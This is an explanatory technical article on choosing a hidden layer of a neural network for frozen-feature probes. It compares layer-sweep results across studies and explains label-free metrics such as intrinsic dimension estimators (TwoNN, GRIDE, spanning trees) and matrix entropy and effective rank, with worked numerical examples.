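# Choosing which hidden layer of a network to use: intrinsic dimension, entropy, curvature and other label-free signals

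## Why not simply use the last layer, and how is a choice of layer judged?

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer turns the numbers from the previous layer into a new list of numbers, called a vector. Only the last vector feeds the network's output, but the others, called hidden vectors, are also useful. For example, someone who wants to sort customer emails by topic can take a large network already trained on general text, keep its weights fixed, and train a small classifier on its vectors. Vectors used this way are called frozen features, and the small classifier, often just logistic regression, is called a probe.

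Any layer can supply the frozen features. Most people use the last one, but it is often not the best, and the sure way to find a better one is to test every layer on labelled examples. As a shortcut, researchers compute label-free metrics, which are numbers that describe the shape of a layer's vectors without using labels from the new task. Examples include how many independent directions the vectors fill and how evenly they spread. How useful such a metric is depends on how much the choice of layer affects accuracy and on what counts as a good choice.

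### From a sentence to a vector

Take Llama3 8B, an open language model from Meta with 32 layers. It cuts a sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and every layer produces one vector of 4,096 numbers for each token. A ten-token sentence therefore gives a table of ten rows and 4,096 columns at each layer. A sentence classifier needs one row, so a pooling rule has to merge the ten. Write $H_\ell(x)_t$ for the vector of token $t$ at layer $\ell$, and $T$ for the number of tokens. The two usual rules are the mean and the last token:

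$$h_\ell^{\text{mean}}(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H_\ell(x)_t, \qquad h_\ell^{\text{last}}(x) = H_\ell(x)_T$$

Llama3 is autoregressive: it was trained to predict each token from the ones before it. A token's vector can draw only on that token and earlier ones, so only the last token's vector can reflect the whole sentence. Even so, the mean of all the token vectors often works better. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, compared the two methods on triplets made up of a sentence, a paraphrase of it, and a distractor that shares most of its words but means something else. They counted how often the sentence and its paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to the distractor. In ordinary language models, the last token did consistently worse than the mean on one of their two test sets and often did about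 as well on the other.

One pass through the network computes all 32 layers, so getting 32 candidate vectors takes little more computation than getting one. Most of the work is in judging them. A layer sweep trains and tests a probe on every layer. The layer whose probe scores best is called the oracle layer for that model and task, because nobody can identify it without the test results. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) ran one of the largest sweeps so far, with more than 144,000 probe evaluations on vision and language models. For text, they followed a standard recipe of drawing 8 to 16 training examples per label, fitting a logistic regression, measuring its accuracy on held-out examples, and repeating the process ten times.

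### How accuracy changes with depth

*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested every layer of several kinds of language model, and much of the later work aims to repeat or correct that experiment. The models included Pythia and Llama3, which are autoregressive transformers; BERT, a transformer that reads a sentence in both directions at once; and Mamba, which carries a running state along the text instead of using attention. They were tested on 32 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), a standard collection for testing text vectors. Ten were classification tasks, nine asked how similar two sentences are, and the rest covered clustering, reranking and the classification of sentence pairs. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last. Averaged over tasks, the best intermediate layer led by 2 to 16%, and it was often near the middle of the network.

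The comparison slightly favors the middle layers, because the best of many noisy scores will usually beat any single one of them even if all the layers are equally good. This noise could hardly produce a 16% difference, but it makes the differences at the low end of the range less convincing.

In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on 32 MTEB tasks with mostly larger autoregressive models, including Llama3 8B, Qwen2 7B and Gemma 7B. Scores peaked between 25 and 75% of the way through the network, where they were 10 to 20% higher than in the early and late layers.

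Newer measurements show smaller gains. Odonnat and colleagues avoided the best-of-many problem by fixing the depth for all models. They tested nine Qwen3, Llama3 and Gemma3 models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, on 24 classification tasks in 31 languages. The output of the layer at 60% depth beat the last layer's output in eight of the nine models, but the differences ranged only from −1.1 to +1.3 percentage points. The vector just after the second normalisation step inside the layer at 60% depth did better, beating the usual last-layer output by 2.0 to 3.5 points.

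Both studies include Llama3 8B or a close relative, so the choice of model cannot fully explain why the effect differs in size. The tasks may also contribute, because similarity and clustering tasks use distances between the raw vectors. A few directions with very large values can distort those distances, whereas a trained probe can learn to give such directions less weight. Neither paper tests this explanation.

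Studies also disagree about where the best layers are. Rizwan and colleagues evaluated Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two text-embedding models on MTEB. In classification, retrieval and sentence similarity, scores rose at first, fell or stalled at around 40 to 60% depth, and then recovered to peak in the last few layers, though not reliably in the very last. The two earlier studies found the best layers in the same range where these scores fell or stalled. *LLM-based Embeddings* (2026) also points to late layers. It took vectors from inside the attention step and found that LLaMA-2 7B peaked in the late-middle layers, with the best layer varying by task. These papers mostly agree that the last layer is a poor default but not on what should replace it, so a rule taken from one could select a layer that another found to perform poorly.

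Vision models at first seemed to be an exception. Skean and colleagues probed five image transformers on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. In four of them, accuracy rose right up to the final layers. These were ViT, which learned from labelled images, BEiT and MAE, which learned to fill in hidden patches, and DINOv2, which learned to give altered copies of an image similar vectors. The fifth, AIM, was trained autoregressively, predicting image patches one after another as a language model predicts words, and its accuracy peaked in the middle layers. They concluded that autoregressive training moves the best layer inward.

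That conclusion was too narrow. In *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026), Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues pointed out that the tested models' training data included ImageNet. They probed a ViT on 11 other benchmarks, including sketches and artificially corrupted photos. The more the new images differed from the training data, the worse the final layers did, and the middle layers overtook them. Meta's *Perception Encoder* (2025) describes another exception, a model trained to match images with text. It is not autoregressive, yet its best general-purpose vectors are in its intermediate layers.

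Odonnat and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger sweep of 15 vision models and 18 datasets. The gain from moving off the last-layer output was larger on harder datasets, with a rank correlation of 0.87 (1 is perfect agreement). For the mid-sized DINOv2, the best location in the network beat the last-layer output by 0.1 points on photographs of flowers and 8.4 points on quick doodles. When they trained the probe on clean photos and tested it on corrupted ones, the best depth moved earlier as the corruption got worse.

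### Why the last layer is special

In an autoregressive language model, only the last layer's output is turned directly into a prediction. A fixed matrix converts each last-layer vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and training pushes the vector towards whatever gives the true next token the highest score. After "The film was a waste of two", for example, the vector has to give "hours" a high score. Someone sorting reviews wants to know that the review is negative, but training does not reward the last layer for keeping that information easy to read once it has been used for the prediction. Earlier layers are under less direct pressure to predict the next token, and they have to carry whatever the remaining layers need, which includes a good deal about the meaning of the sentence.

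If this account is right, the best layer should depend on the task, and Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that it does. They applied the model's own output matrix to each layer's vectors, as if the network ended there, a technique known as the logit lens. Perplexity, which expresses the uncertainty of a prediction as roughly a number of equally likely next tokens, fell from above 10,000 in the early layers to between 10 and 25 at the end. Next-token prediction kept improving up to the last layer, while the same kinds of model performed best on embedding tasks in the middle layers.

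The cleanest comparison uses the same questions for both readings, taken from ARC Easy, a multiple-choice test of school science. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues scored the answers through the output matrix, accuracy stayed roughly flat until about half depth and then climbed. When they trained a linear probe instead, accuracy peaked at 25 to 75% depth and then declined. Because the output matrix was fitted to the last layer, it could put earlier layers at a disadvantage. They checked this on three models with a variant that trains a separate small translation for each layer, and the curves for the multiple-choice tests kept their shape.

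The best layer can also depend on how the sentence's vector is extracted. Some methods put the sentence in a prompt that asks for its meaning in one word, then use the vector of the final token. *ReverseEOL* (2026) tested two such methods on three language models and found that the next-to-last layer was best or very close to it, and that the last layer was again worse. A late peak makes sense here because the prompt makes the next token a summary of the sentence.

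Retraining gives a more direct test, because it changes the job of the last layer. When Odonnat and colleagues let the weights of their ViT adapt to each new dataset before probing it, the best layer moved to the end of the network. *Layer-Readout Interfaces in EEG Foundation Models* (2026) reports a similar reversal in networks for brain recordings. A middle layer was preferable while the network stayed frozen, but after light retraining of every block the final layer reached 79.57% on one task against 78.59% for the fixed middle layer. (The score is the chance that the classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.)

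Models trained to produce good embeddings should gain less from using an earlier layer, and some do. *Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think* (2026) tested such models on matching queries to documents token by token, taking the token vectors from different layers. For jina-embeddings-v4, the final layer was best by more than 2.5 points. For Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B, layers 4 to 28 all scored within 0.8 points of each other, and the best layer scored 0.06 points above the final one.

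So the last layer is a good choice when the new task resembles the one the network was trained on. This is usually not the case when a frozen language model is used for classification.

### What a label-free metric would save

A label-free metric needs only a sample of inputs and one pass through the network. It mainly saves the work of labelling data. It saves less compute, because fitting a logistic regression to pooled vectors is quick compared with running the model, though the fits add up over many layers, tasks and models.

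For a given set of input texts, a label-free metric ranks the layers the same way whether the user wants to sort the texts by topic, by sentiment or by author. If the best layer differs between those tasks, one ranking cannot be right for all of them. At most, the metric can find a layer that is good for many tasks.

A label-free score could also answer two separate questions. The within-model question is which layer of a given network to use. The candidate layers share the same training data and usually the same vector width. The cross-model question is which of several networks has the better features, and these networks differ in training data and width. Gemma3 1B's vectors have 1,152 entries and Llama3 8B's have 4,096, so a score that tends to grow with width may favour Llama3 8B even if its features are no better.

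A metric that ranks the layers within each network correctly can still be a poor guide to which network is better. Suppose two layers of network A have accuracies of 60% and 70% and metric values of 5 and 6, while two layers of network B have accuracies of 75% and 85% and metric values of 2 and 3. Within each network, the layer with the higher value is more accurate. But choosing the highest value across both networks selects the 70% layer of A, which is 15 points less accurate than the better layer of B.

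### Two tests of a metric

The commoner test of a within-model metric is rank correlation. Rank the layers by accuracy, rank them again by the metric, and measure the agreement. With $n$ layers, no ties, and $d_i$ for the difference between the two ranks of layer $i$, Spearman's coefficient is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The rank correlation is 1 for identical orders, −1 for exactly opposite ones, and near 0 when the two are unrelated. The other test is the gap to the oracle, which is the accuracy of the oracle layer minus that of the layer the metric ranks first. A gap of zero means that the metric found the best layer.

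The two tests can disagree badly, as an invented network with six layers shows. Rank 6 is the highest.

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 74 | 62 |
| Rank by accuracy | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Rank by metric A | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Rank by metric B | 5 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 3 |

Metric A swaps the top two layers and ranks the rest correctly. The squared rank differences add up to 2, so $\rho = 1 - 12/210 \approx 0.94$. Despite this high correlation, it selects layer 5 and loses 6 points. Metric B is nearly useless for ranking the layers overall, since its squared differences add up to 40 and $\rho \approx -0.14$, but it selects layer 4 and loses nothing.

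Correlation gives a metric credit for ranking the poor layers correctly, even though nobody would use them. Even ranking the six layers by depth alone, with the last on top, gives a correlation of 0.6, yet it picks a layer 18 points below the best. Any quantity that grows with depth would give the same result. Some studies, including Skean and colleagues in their main comparison of metrics with accuracy, use an unsigned measure of association, so even a strong result doesn't show whether to pick the layer with the highest value or the lowest.

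A single pick can have a small gap by luck, as metric B's probably did. A fair test therefore averages the gap over many models and tasks and compares it with the average for simple rules. In the example, a layer drawn at random loses 14 points on average and the last layer loses 18, so metric A, which loses 6, improves on both. On a curve as flat as that of Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B, almost any choice has a small gap, so a small gap there is not evidence for the metric. The hardest rule to beat may be a fixed depth. Odonnat and colleagues found that always reading at 60% depth, just after the second normalisation step, recovered on average 86% of the gain available from the best location in their language models. They chose that location after seeing the results for the same models, so the figure is somewhat optimistic, but the rule requires no extra computation.

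## How is the intrinsic dimension of a layer estimated?

Intrinsic dimension (ID), one of the most studied label-free metrics, is the number of independent coordinates needed to describe a small region of the set on which a layer's vectors lie. Researchers have to estimate it from a sample of vectors, usually from the distances between close neighbours, and the estimate can be wrong by a factor of three even on simple test data.

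### What intrinsic dimension counts

When a sheet of paper covered with dots is rolled up loosely, each dot has three coordinates in the room, but its distance along the paper and its height are enough to locate it. The sheet so has an ID of 2, although the space around it has three dimensions. A layer of Llama3 8B has vectors with 4,096 dimensions, but the vectors that real text produces fill very little of that space. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, measured five language models with vectors of this width and found IDs on the order of 10.

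An older tool for counting dimensions is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the straight directions along which a cloud of points varies most. PCA counts three dimensions for the rolled-up sheet because the sheet extends in three straight directions. A wire coiled through 50 directions would have an ID of 1 but a PCA count of 50. PCA can be applied to small neighbourhoods, where the sheet is nearly flat, but someone then has to decide which components are small enough to ignore. In *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods*, Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues (2025) tried eight rules for making this decision on a six-dimensional surface in a 36-dimensional space. With identical neighbourhoods, the rules gave estimates from 5.3 to 11.1.

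The ID is a property of the underlying set from which the data points are drawn, as Binnie and colleagues point out. A finite sample doesn't determine the ID, because a sufficiently twisted curve can pass through any finite set of points. Every estimator therefore relies on assumptions about the underlying set, such as that it doesn't bend too sharply between neighbouring points.

In research on fine-tuning, "intrinsic dimension" instead means the number of directions in which training has to change a model's weights to learn a new task.

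### TwoNN: two neighbours per point

Doubling the radius of a disc gives four times the area, doubling the radius of a ball gives eight times the volume, and in $d$ dimensions the factor is $2^d$. A high-dimensional set therefore has much more volume far from a point than near it, so the point's nearest neighbours tend to be about equally far away. Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017) used this in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* to build TwoNN, an estimator that needs only the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours.

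Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the distances from one vector to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, and let $\mu = r_2/r_1$, which is at least 1. Assume that the points have uniform density around this vector, at least as far out as the second neighbour. Given $r_2$, the nearest neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball of radius $r_2$. The chance that it lies within some smaller radius $r$ is the ratio of the two volumes, $(r/r_2)^d$. The ratio $\mu$ exceeds a value $m$ exactly when $r_1$ is below $r_2/m$, so

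$$P(\mu > m) = m^{-d}$$

and differentiating gives the density of $\mu$, known as a Pareto distribution:

$$f(\mu) = d\,\mu^{-(d+1)}, \qquad \mu \ge 1$$

The density of the points does not affect the ratio of the two distances, because both shrink by the same factor in a crowded region. The method can therefore handle data with both crowded and empty regions, as long as the density hardly changes within each small neighbourhood.

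With $N$ vectors, and treating their ratios as independent, the log-likelihood of a dimension $d$ is $N\ln d - (d+1)\sum_i \ln\mu_i$. Setting its derivative, $N/d - \sum_i \ln\mu_i$, to zero gives the maximum-likelihood estimate

$$\hat d = \frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\mu_i}$$

For example, suppose five vectors have the following ratios.

| | | | | | | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\mu$ | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.02 | 1.20 | 1.08 | |
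| $\ln\mu$ | 0.0488 | 0.0953 | 0.0198 | 0.1823 | 0.0770 | 0.4232 |

The estimate is $5/0.4232 \approx 11.8$. The ratio of 1.20 accounts for 43% of the sum. Changing it to 1.10 would raise the estimate to 14.9, and changing it to 1.40 would lower it to 8.7. Small ratios matter much less. Changing 1.02 to 1.01 would only raise the estimate to 12.1.

Five points are far too few for a reliable estimate. Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021) derived the exact uncertainty in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*. Their unbiased version of the estimator replaces $N$ with $N-1$, which gives 9.5 here, and their 95% confidence interval runs from 3.8 to 24.2. With 10,000 vectors, the standard error falls to about 1% of the estimate, but this includes only the error from random sampling, not errors from uneven density or noise.

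Facco and colleagues estimated $d$ by fitting a line instead of using the formula. Since $-\ln P(\mu > m) = d \ln m$, they plotted the left side, estimated from the observed ratios, against $\ln m$ and took the slope as $d$. They excluded the largest 10% of ratios because a few outliers can ruin the fit. On 2,500 points from a heavy-tailed distribution in 20 dimensions, the fit to all the ratios gave 6.05, and the trimmed fit gave 22.16. Both fits gave 2.01 on a Swiss roll.

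The trimming is meant for the line fit. In the maximum-likelihood formula, simply dropping the largest tenth of the ratios raises the estimate by about 34% in a large sample, even when every assumption holds. Both versions are called TwoNN, so a paper needs to state which one it used.

### Levina-Bickel and GRIDE: more neighbours

TwoNN gets very little information from each point. An older estimator, which Elizaveta Levina and Peter Bickel published in 2004, uses the distances to the $k$ nearest neighbours. At a single point it gives

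$$\hat d_k = \left[\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\ln\frac{r_k}{r_j}\right]^{-1}$$

With $k = 2$ this is $1/\ln\mu$. Levina and Bickel then averaged the estimates over all points. David MacKay and Zoubin Ghahramani pointed out that the maximum likelihood way to combine them is the harmonic mean, which averages the inverses and then inverts the result. For the five ratios above, the ordinary mean of the single-point estimates is 20.0, while the harmonic mean is 11.8, the same as TwoNN. In tests by Binnie and colleagues, the ordinary mean gave estimates that were far too high for small $k$, and the harmonic mean corrected most of the error.

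A larger $k$ steadies the estimate, but the sum still includes the shortest distances, which suffer most from noise. GRIDE, the generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator of Denti and colleagues, leaves them out. It compares the distance to neighbour $2k$ with the distance to neighbour $k$ and ignores everything closer. With $\mu = r_{2k}/r_k$ and the same assumption of uniform density, now out to neighbour $2k$, the density becomes

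$$f(\mu) = C_k\, d\,\mu^{-(kd+1)}\left(1-\mu^{-d}\right)^{k-1}$$

where the constant $C_k = (2k-1)!/((k-1)!)^2$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting $k=1$ gives back TwoNN. For larger $k$ no formula gives the best $d$, so a computer searches for the value that makes the observed ratios most likely.

Denti and colleagues show that noise can distort estimates based on the closest neighbours. They generated each of 5,000 three-dimensional points from a single random number, so the points lay on a curve with an ID of 1, and then added a little noise to every coordinate. TwoNN gave an ID of 2.99 because, at the scale of the two nearest neighbours, the noise had spread the points in all three dimensions. GRIDE can use more distant neighbours, but it then needs the curve to be nearly straight, and the density nearly constant, over a longer stretch. *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension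 estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification* (2024) handles this trade-off by choosing a separate neighbourhood size for each point.

### Trees and topology: how length grows

Another family of estimators avoids the assumption of locally uniform density. Connect all the points with straight segments so that every point is reachable from every other and the total length is as small as possible. The result is a minimum spanning tree. If the points lie along a wire, adding more of them leaves the total length almost unchanged. If they fill a square, the length grows as the square root of the number of points $n$. In $d$ dimensions it grows as $n^{(d-1)/d}$. The procedure is to draw subsamples of increasing size, plot the logarithm of the tree's length against the logarithm of $n$, and measure the slope $m$. Then

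$$\hat d = \frac{1}{1-m}$$

Persistent homology, a method from topology, can also estimate the dimension. It grows a ball around every point and records the size at which separate clusters merge. These merging distances match the edge lengths of the minimum spanning tree, so both methods give the same dimension.

Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot (2026), in *IDEST*, use the tree estimator to rank vision models and argue that it is safer than the neighbour-based methods. On a helix with evenly spaced points, the tree estimator converges to the correct value of 1, Levina-Bickel does not, and TwoNN diverges to infinity. TwoNN diverges because each point's two nearest neighbours are almost equally far away, so $\ln\mu$ is close to zero. Real features are never this regular, but the objection is still partly relevant because some training methods are designed to push vectors apart, which makes their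 spacing more even than chance would.

The tree estimator is less reliable at high dimensions, where the slope is close to 1 and a small error in it changes the estimate a lot. A slope of 0.94 gives an ID of 16.7, 0.95 gives 20, and 0.96 gives 25. Mordacq and colleagues describe the method as robust to noise, but Binnie and colleagues found that the persistent-homology version overestimates ID when noise is present and otherwise performs about as well as other estimators.

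### Why high dimensions come out too low

Any realistic sample of a high-dimensional set is sparse. Halving the typical distance between neighbours takes four times as many points on a sheet and about a million times as many in 20 dimensions. The nearest neighbours are therefore far away, and a neighbourhood that should be small and uniform covers a large part of the set, including its edges. Because there are no points beyond an edge, the number of neighbours within distance $r$ grows more slowly than $r^d$, and the estimated dimension is lower than $d$.

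A high-dimensional set also has a larger share of its volume near the edge. The outer tenth of the radius contains 19% of a disc's area, but 88% of a 20-dimensional ball's volume. TwoNN ratios also change less with dimension when the dimension is high. The median ratio should be about 1.41 in two dimensions, 1.035 in 20 and 1.017 in 40, so small distortions in distance can hide the difference between 20 and 40 dimensions.

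For these reasons, Denti and colleagues advise treating TwoNN estimates as lower bounds when the dimension is high. More data helps, but slowly. Binnie and colleagues raised the sample from 625 to 5,000 points and found that most estimators would still need many more on the harder test sets. They also often got overestimates on sets of rotation matrices, so a correction factor tuned on balls and spheres could increase the error.

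An ID profile plots ID against layer depth. It uses the same inputs at every layer, so the sample size is constant along the curve. But the bias lowers high values more than low ones, so a peak will probably look flatter than it is. Comparing peak heights between papers with different sample sizes is even riskier.

### Noise, duplicates and the choice of inputs

Noise raises the estimate, and more data can make this worse. Facco and colleagues simulated 50,000 points on a flat sheet with a little noise in 20 further directions. In subsamples of around 1,000 points, neighbours were far apart compared with the noise, and TwoNN gave the correct dimension of 2. In larger subsamples, neighbours were closer together, so the noise had more effect on the distances between them and the estimate rose. They recommend looking for a plateau, a range of sample sizes over which the estimate stays constant.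 GRIDE allows the same check on the full dataset, because raising $k$ also measures the dimension at larger distances.

Duplicates have the opposite effect. If two inputs have identical vectors, $r_1$ is zero and the ratio is infinite or undefined. Near-duplicates are almost as harmful because they make the ratio very large. If the vector with the ratio of 1.20 in the example had a near-copy in the sample, so that its second neighbour was ten times as far away as its first, the estimate would drop from 11.8 to 2.0.

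In language models, even distinct texts can produce duplicate vectors. Before the first attention step, a token's vector depends only on the token itself and, in some models, on its position. If the features are last-token vectors from 20-token snippets, every snippet that ends in "the" has the same vector at that stage. The earliest point of an ID profile can therefore be meaningless. Mean pooling mostly avoids this problem, but it produces a different set of points with its own ID, so profiles computed with different pooling rules are not interchangeable.

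Stretching some coordinates can also change the ID estimated from a finite sample, because it can change which points are nearest neighbours. However, Schulte, Rügamer and Nagler (2025) prove in *Adjustment for Confounding using Pre-Trained Representations* that an invertible linear map, such as a rotation or a stretch of some coordinates, leaves the true ID unchanged.

The ID also depends on the inputs. When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the tokens of their texts, the ID in the middle layers fell. In *Pre-processing and Compression*, Konz and Mazurowski (2024) trained six image networks on each of 11 datasets and applied the Levina-Bickel estimator with $k=20$. The average peak ID ranged from 6 for prostate scans to 39 for ImageNet photographs. Both the weights and the images differed between datasets, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the inputs, but it does show that a network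 design has no typical ID.

Even the shape of the profile can change with the set-up. Cheng and colleagues took one vector from each of thousands of unrelated snippets and found that the ID was highest in the middle layers of most models. In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026), Zhang, Shen and colleagues took a vector at each step of a model's written solutions to maths problems and found that the ID fell in the middle layers. Consecutive steps of one solution are closely related, which breaks the assumption that the points are independent. The two studies also used different models and estimators, so it's unclear which difference matters most.

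### How far estimators disagree

Direct comparisons of estimators on real features are rare. Schulte and colleagues passed 3,769 chest X-rays through several networks with the same architecture, took the 1,024-dimensional vectors from the last hidden layer, and applied three estimators: Levina-Bickel, local PCA and one based on the angles between neighbours. The estimates varied with both the network and the estimator, though all were much smaller than 1,024. Levina-Bickel used 5 neighbours, the angle method 25 and local PCA 50, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the estimator from that of the number of neighbours.

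Tests on artificial data with a known ID give little reason to trust exact estimates. Binnie and colleagues found that most estimators do well up to about six dimensions but poorly beyond that, and that none does consistently well on the curved or unevenly sampled datasets. Their main test sets also lie in spaces of at most 96 dimensions, while a typical language-model layer has 4,096. All the methods give layer vectors a low ID compared with their width, so that result is safe, but a claim that one layer has an ID of 14 and the next 16 needs much more support.

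Two groups using the same estimator can get different estimates if they choose different scales. With GRIDE, Cheng and colleagues chose $k$ by looking for a plateau by eye for every combination of model, corpus and layer, and report that their results were robust to the choice. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) lists one $k$ for each model, also taken from a plateau. *Triple Phase Transitions* (2025) instead uses the $k$ at which the mean ID across layers levels off at its maximum. If $k$ changes from layer to layer, part of a bump in the ID profile may come from the change of scale.

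### Computing a profile that others can reproduce

The protocol of Cheng and colleagues is a good starting point for language models. The steps below follow it, with a few additions to deal with the problems described above.

1. Record the exact model version and the place in each layer where the vectors come from. Cheng and colleagues read each layer's output, after both its attention step and its feed-forward step.
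2. Draw distinct inputs of equal length from a named corpus. They drew 50,000 sequences of 20 tokens from each of three corpora and split each set into five parts of 10,000. Repeating part of the work with 128-token sequences gave very similar results.
3. Choose one pooling rule and use it at every layer. They used the last token.
4. Count identical vectors at each layer. If only a few inputs cause them, remove those inputs from all layers, so that the sample size stays the same. If the earliest layer consists largely of duplicates, leave it off the curve.
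5. Compute Euclidean distances in 32-bit precision, because coarser rounding can create false ties. For 10,000 vectors, the full table of distances takes about 400 megabytes per layer.
6. Run GRIDE with $k = 1, 2, 4, 8$ and so on, and plot the estimate against $k$ for every layer. The Python package DADApy includes the estimator, as does *intRinsic* (2021), a package for the language R. Binnie and colleagues have also added it to their own version of the Python package scikit-dimension.
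7. Pick a single $k$ from a range where the curves are flat, before looking at any probe results, and publish the curves. If a layer has no plateau, report a range for it.
8. Repeat the calculation on each part of the data and show the spread. Then repeat it with half the inputs. If the peak moves to another layer, the sample is too small to say where the peak is.
9. Compute the profile again with an estimator of a different kind, such as the spanning tree, on the same vectors. Publish the code and the list of inputs along with both curves.

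## What do entropy, effective rank and invariance scores measure?

Other label-free metrics directly measure how far a layer's vectors spread in each direction, which intrinsic dimension doesn't depend on. Some need only the layer's vectors, while others also compare the vectors of slightly altered copies of each input. Some of their names overlap, so two papers that both report an "effective rank" may have computed different things.

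### Four scores from one matrix

The rows of a matrix $Z$ are $N$ vectors from a layer. The singular value decomposition of $Z$ finds the direction along which the vectors' squared coordinates have the largest sum, then the direction perpendicular to it with the largest sum, and so on. The singular value $\sigma_i$ is the square root of the sum for direction $i$. The squares $\sigma_i^2$ are also the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix $K = ZZ^\top$, the table of dot products between all pairs of vectors.

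Dividing each square by the total gives the share of direction $i$, and the entropy of these shares is the matrix-based entropy:

$$q_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}, \qquad S_1 = -\sum_i q_i \ln q_i$$

$S_1$ is 0 if one direction has all the weight and $\ln r$ if $r$ directions share it equally, so $\exp(S_1)$ is a soft count of directions. Sanchez Giraldo, Rao and Principe (2012) introduced the idea in *Measures of Entropy from Data Using Infinitely Divisible Kernels* because they wanted an entropy they could compute without first estimating a probability distribution.

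Their version has an adjustable order $\alpha$, which Skean and colleagues also use:

$$S_\alpha = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\ln\sum_i q_i^\alpha$$

Letting $\alpha$ approach 1 gives $S_1$. Setting $\alpha = 2$ and taking the exponential gives the participation ratio, $1/\sum_i q_i^2$. This can be computed without decomposing $K$, because it equals the squared trace of $K$ divided by the sum of the squared entries of $K$. Larger values of $\alpha$ give the strongest directions more weight. As $\alpha$ goes to infinity, $\exp(S_\alpha)$ approaches $1/q_1$, where $q_1$, the largest share, is the anisotropy.

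Effective rank is older and slightly different. Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, normalised the singular values without squaring them:

$$p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

*RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) adds a tiny constant to each $p_i$ in this formula and uses the result to score the quality of image networks.

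A matrix with singular values 3, 1, 1 and 1 shows the difference. Its ordinary rank, the number of nonzero singular values, is 4.

| Score | Shares | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential of matrix-based entropy | 0.75, 0.083, 0.083, 0.083 | 2.31 |
| Effective rank | 0.5, 0.167, 0.167, 0.167 | 3.46 |
| Participation ratio | 0.75, 0.083, 0.083, 0.083 | 1.71 |
| Anisotropy | 0.75, 0.083, 0.083, 0.083 | 0.75 |

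Squaring the singular values can also change which layer ranks first. Suppose one layer has a singular value of 100 and a thousand singular values of 1, and another has ten equal singular values. The effective rank, which uses unsquared values, is about 724 for the first layer and 10 for the second. The exponential of the matrix-based entropy, which uses squared values, is about 2.5 and 10. A paper that reports a "spectral entropy" therefore needs to specify whether the singular values were squared.

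Roy and Vetterli interpret effective rank as the average number of significant dimensions, based on a theorem about how many coefficients it takes to approximate random vectors. In that theorem, the $\sigma_i$ are the variances of the random vectors. But the variances of a layer's centred vectors are proportional to $\sigma_i^2$, so the interpretation fits $\exp(S_1)$ better than RankMe.

### What changes the scores without changing the information

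Rotating all the vectors or multiplying them by the same constant leaves the four scores unchanged, but two other harmless changes can alter them a lot.

Shifting all the vectors by the same amount can change these scores. Take the four vectors (10, 1, 0), (10, −1, 0), (10, 0, 1) and (10, 0, −1). The first coordinate is always 10, so it doesn't help distinguish them, but it produces an anisotropy of 0.99 and a soft count of 1.06 directions. Subtracting the mean vector first gives an anisotropy of 0.5 and a count of exactly 2. A probe with an intercept, the constant term in a linear classifier, can do equally well either way. Skean and colleagues' definition of entropy doesn't subtract the mean, so a low entropy can simply mean that a layer's vectors share a large offset.

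The other is a stretch along some directions. Dividing the strongest direction of the 3, 1, 1, 1 matrix by 3 makes all four singular values equal and raises every soft count to 4. This change adds no information, since a linear probe can undo it by changing one weight, though a probe trained with a penalty on large weights may do somewhat better or worse afterwards. In *LiDAR*, Thilak, Huang and colleagues (2023) object generally to judging features by their spectrum, because a linear map can give the spectrum almost any shape. They add that even a random mapping can have a high effective rank.

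### Within one text or across many

Skean and colleagues call the matrix-based entropy "prompt entropy" when the rows of $Z$ are the token vectors of one text. It measures how varied those vectors are, and it is usually averaged over a sample of texts. They call it "dataset entropy" when each row is the mean of a different text's token vectors.

The two can be at opposite extremes. Let $e_1$ to $e_4$ be four perpendicular vectors of length 1, and consider four texts of four tokens each.

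- If every token in text 1 has the vector $e_1$, every token in text 2 has $e_2$, and so on, each text uses a single direction and its prompt entropy is 0. The four mean vectors are perpendicular, so the dataset entropy is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$, the maximum for four texts.
- If every text contains the vectors $e_1$ to $e_4$ once each, in a different order, each prompt entropy is $\ln 4$. All four texts now have the same mean vector, so the dataset entropy is 0.

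A probe on mean-pooled vectors could tell the texts apart perfectly in the first case and not at all in the second. Real layers are less extreme, but the example shows why a paper that reports only "entropy" is hard to interpret.

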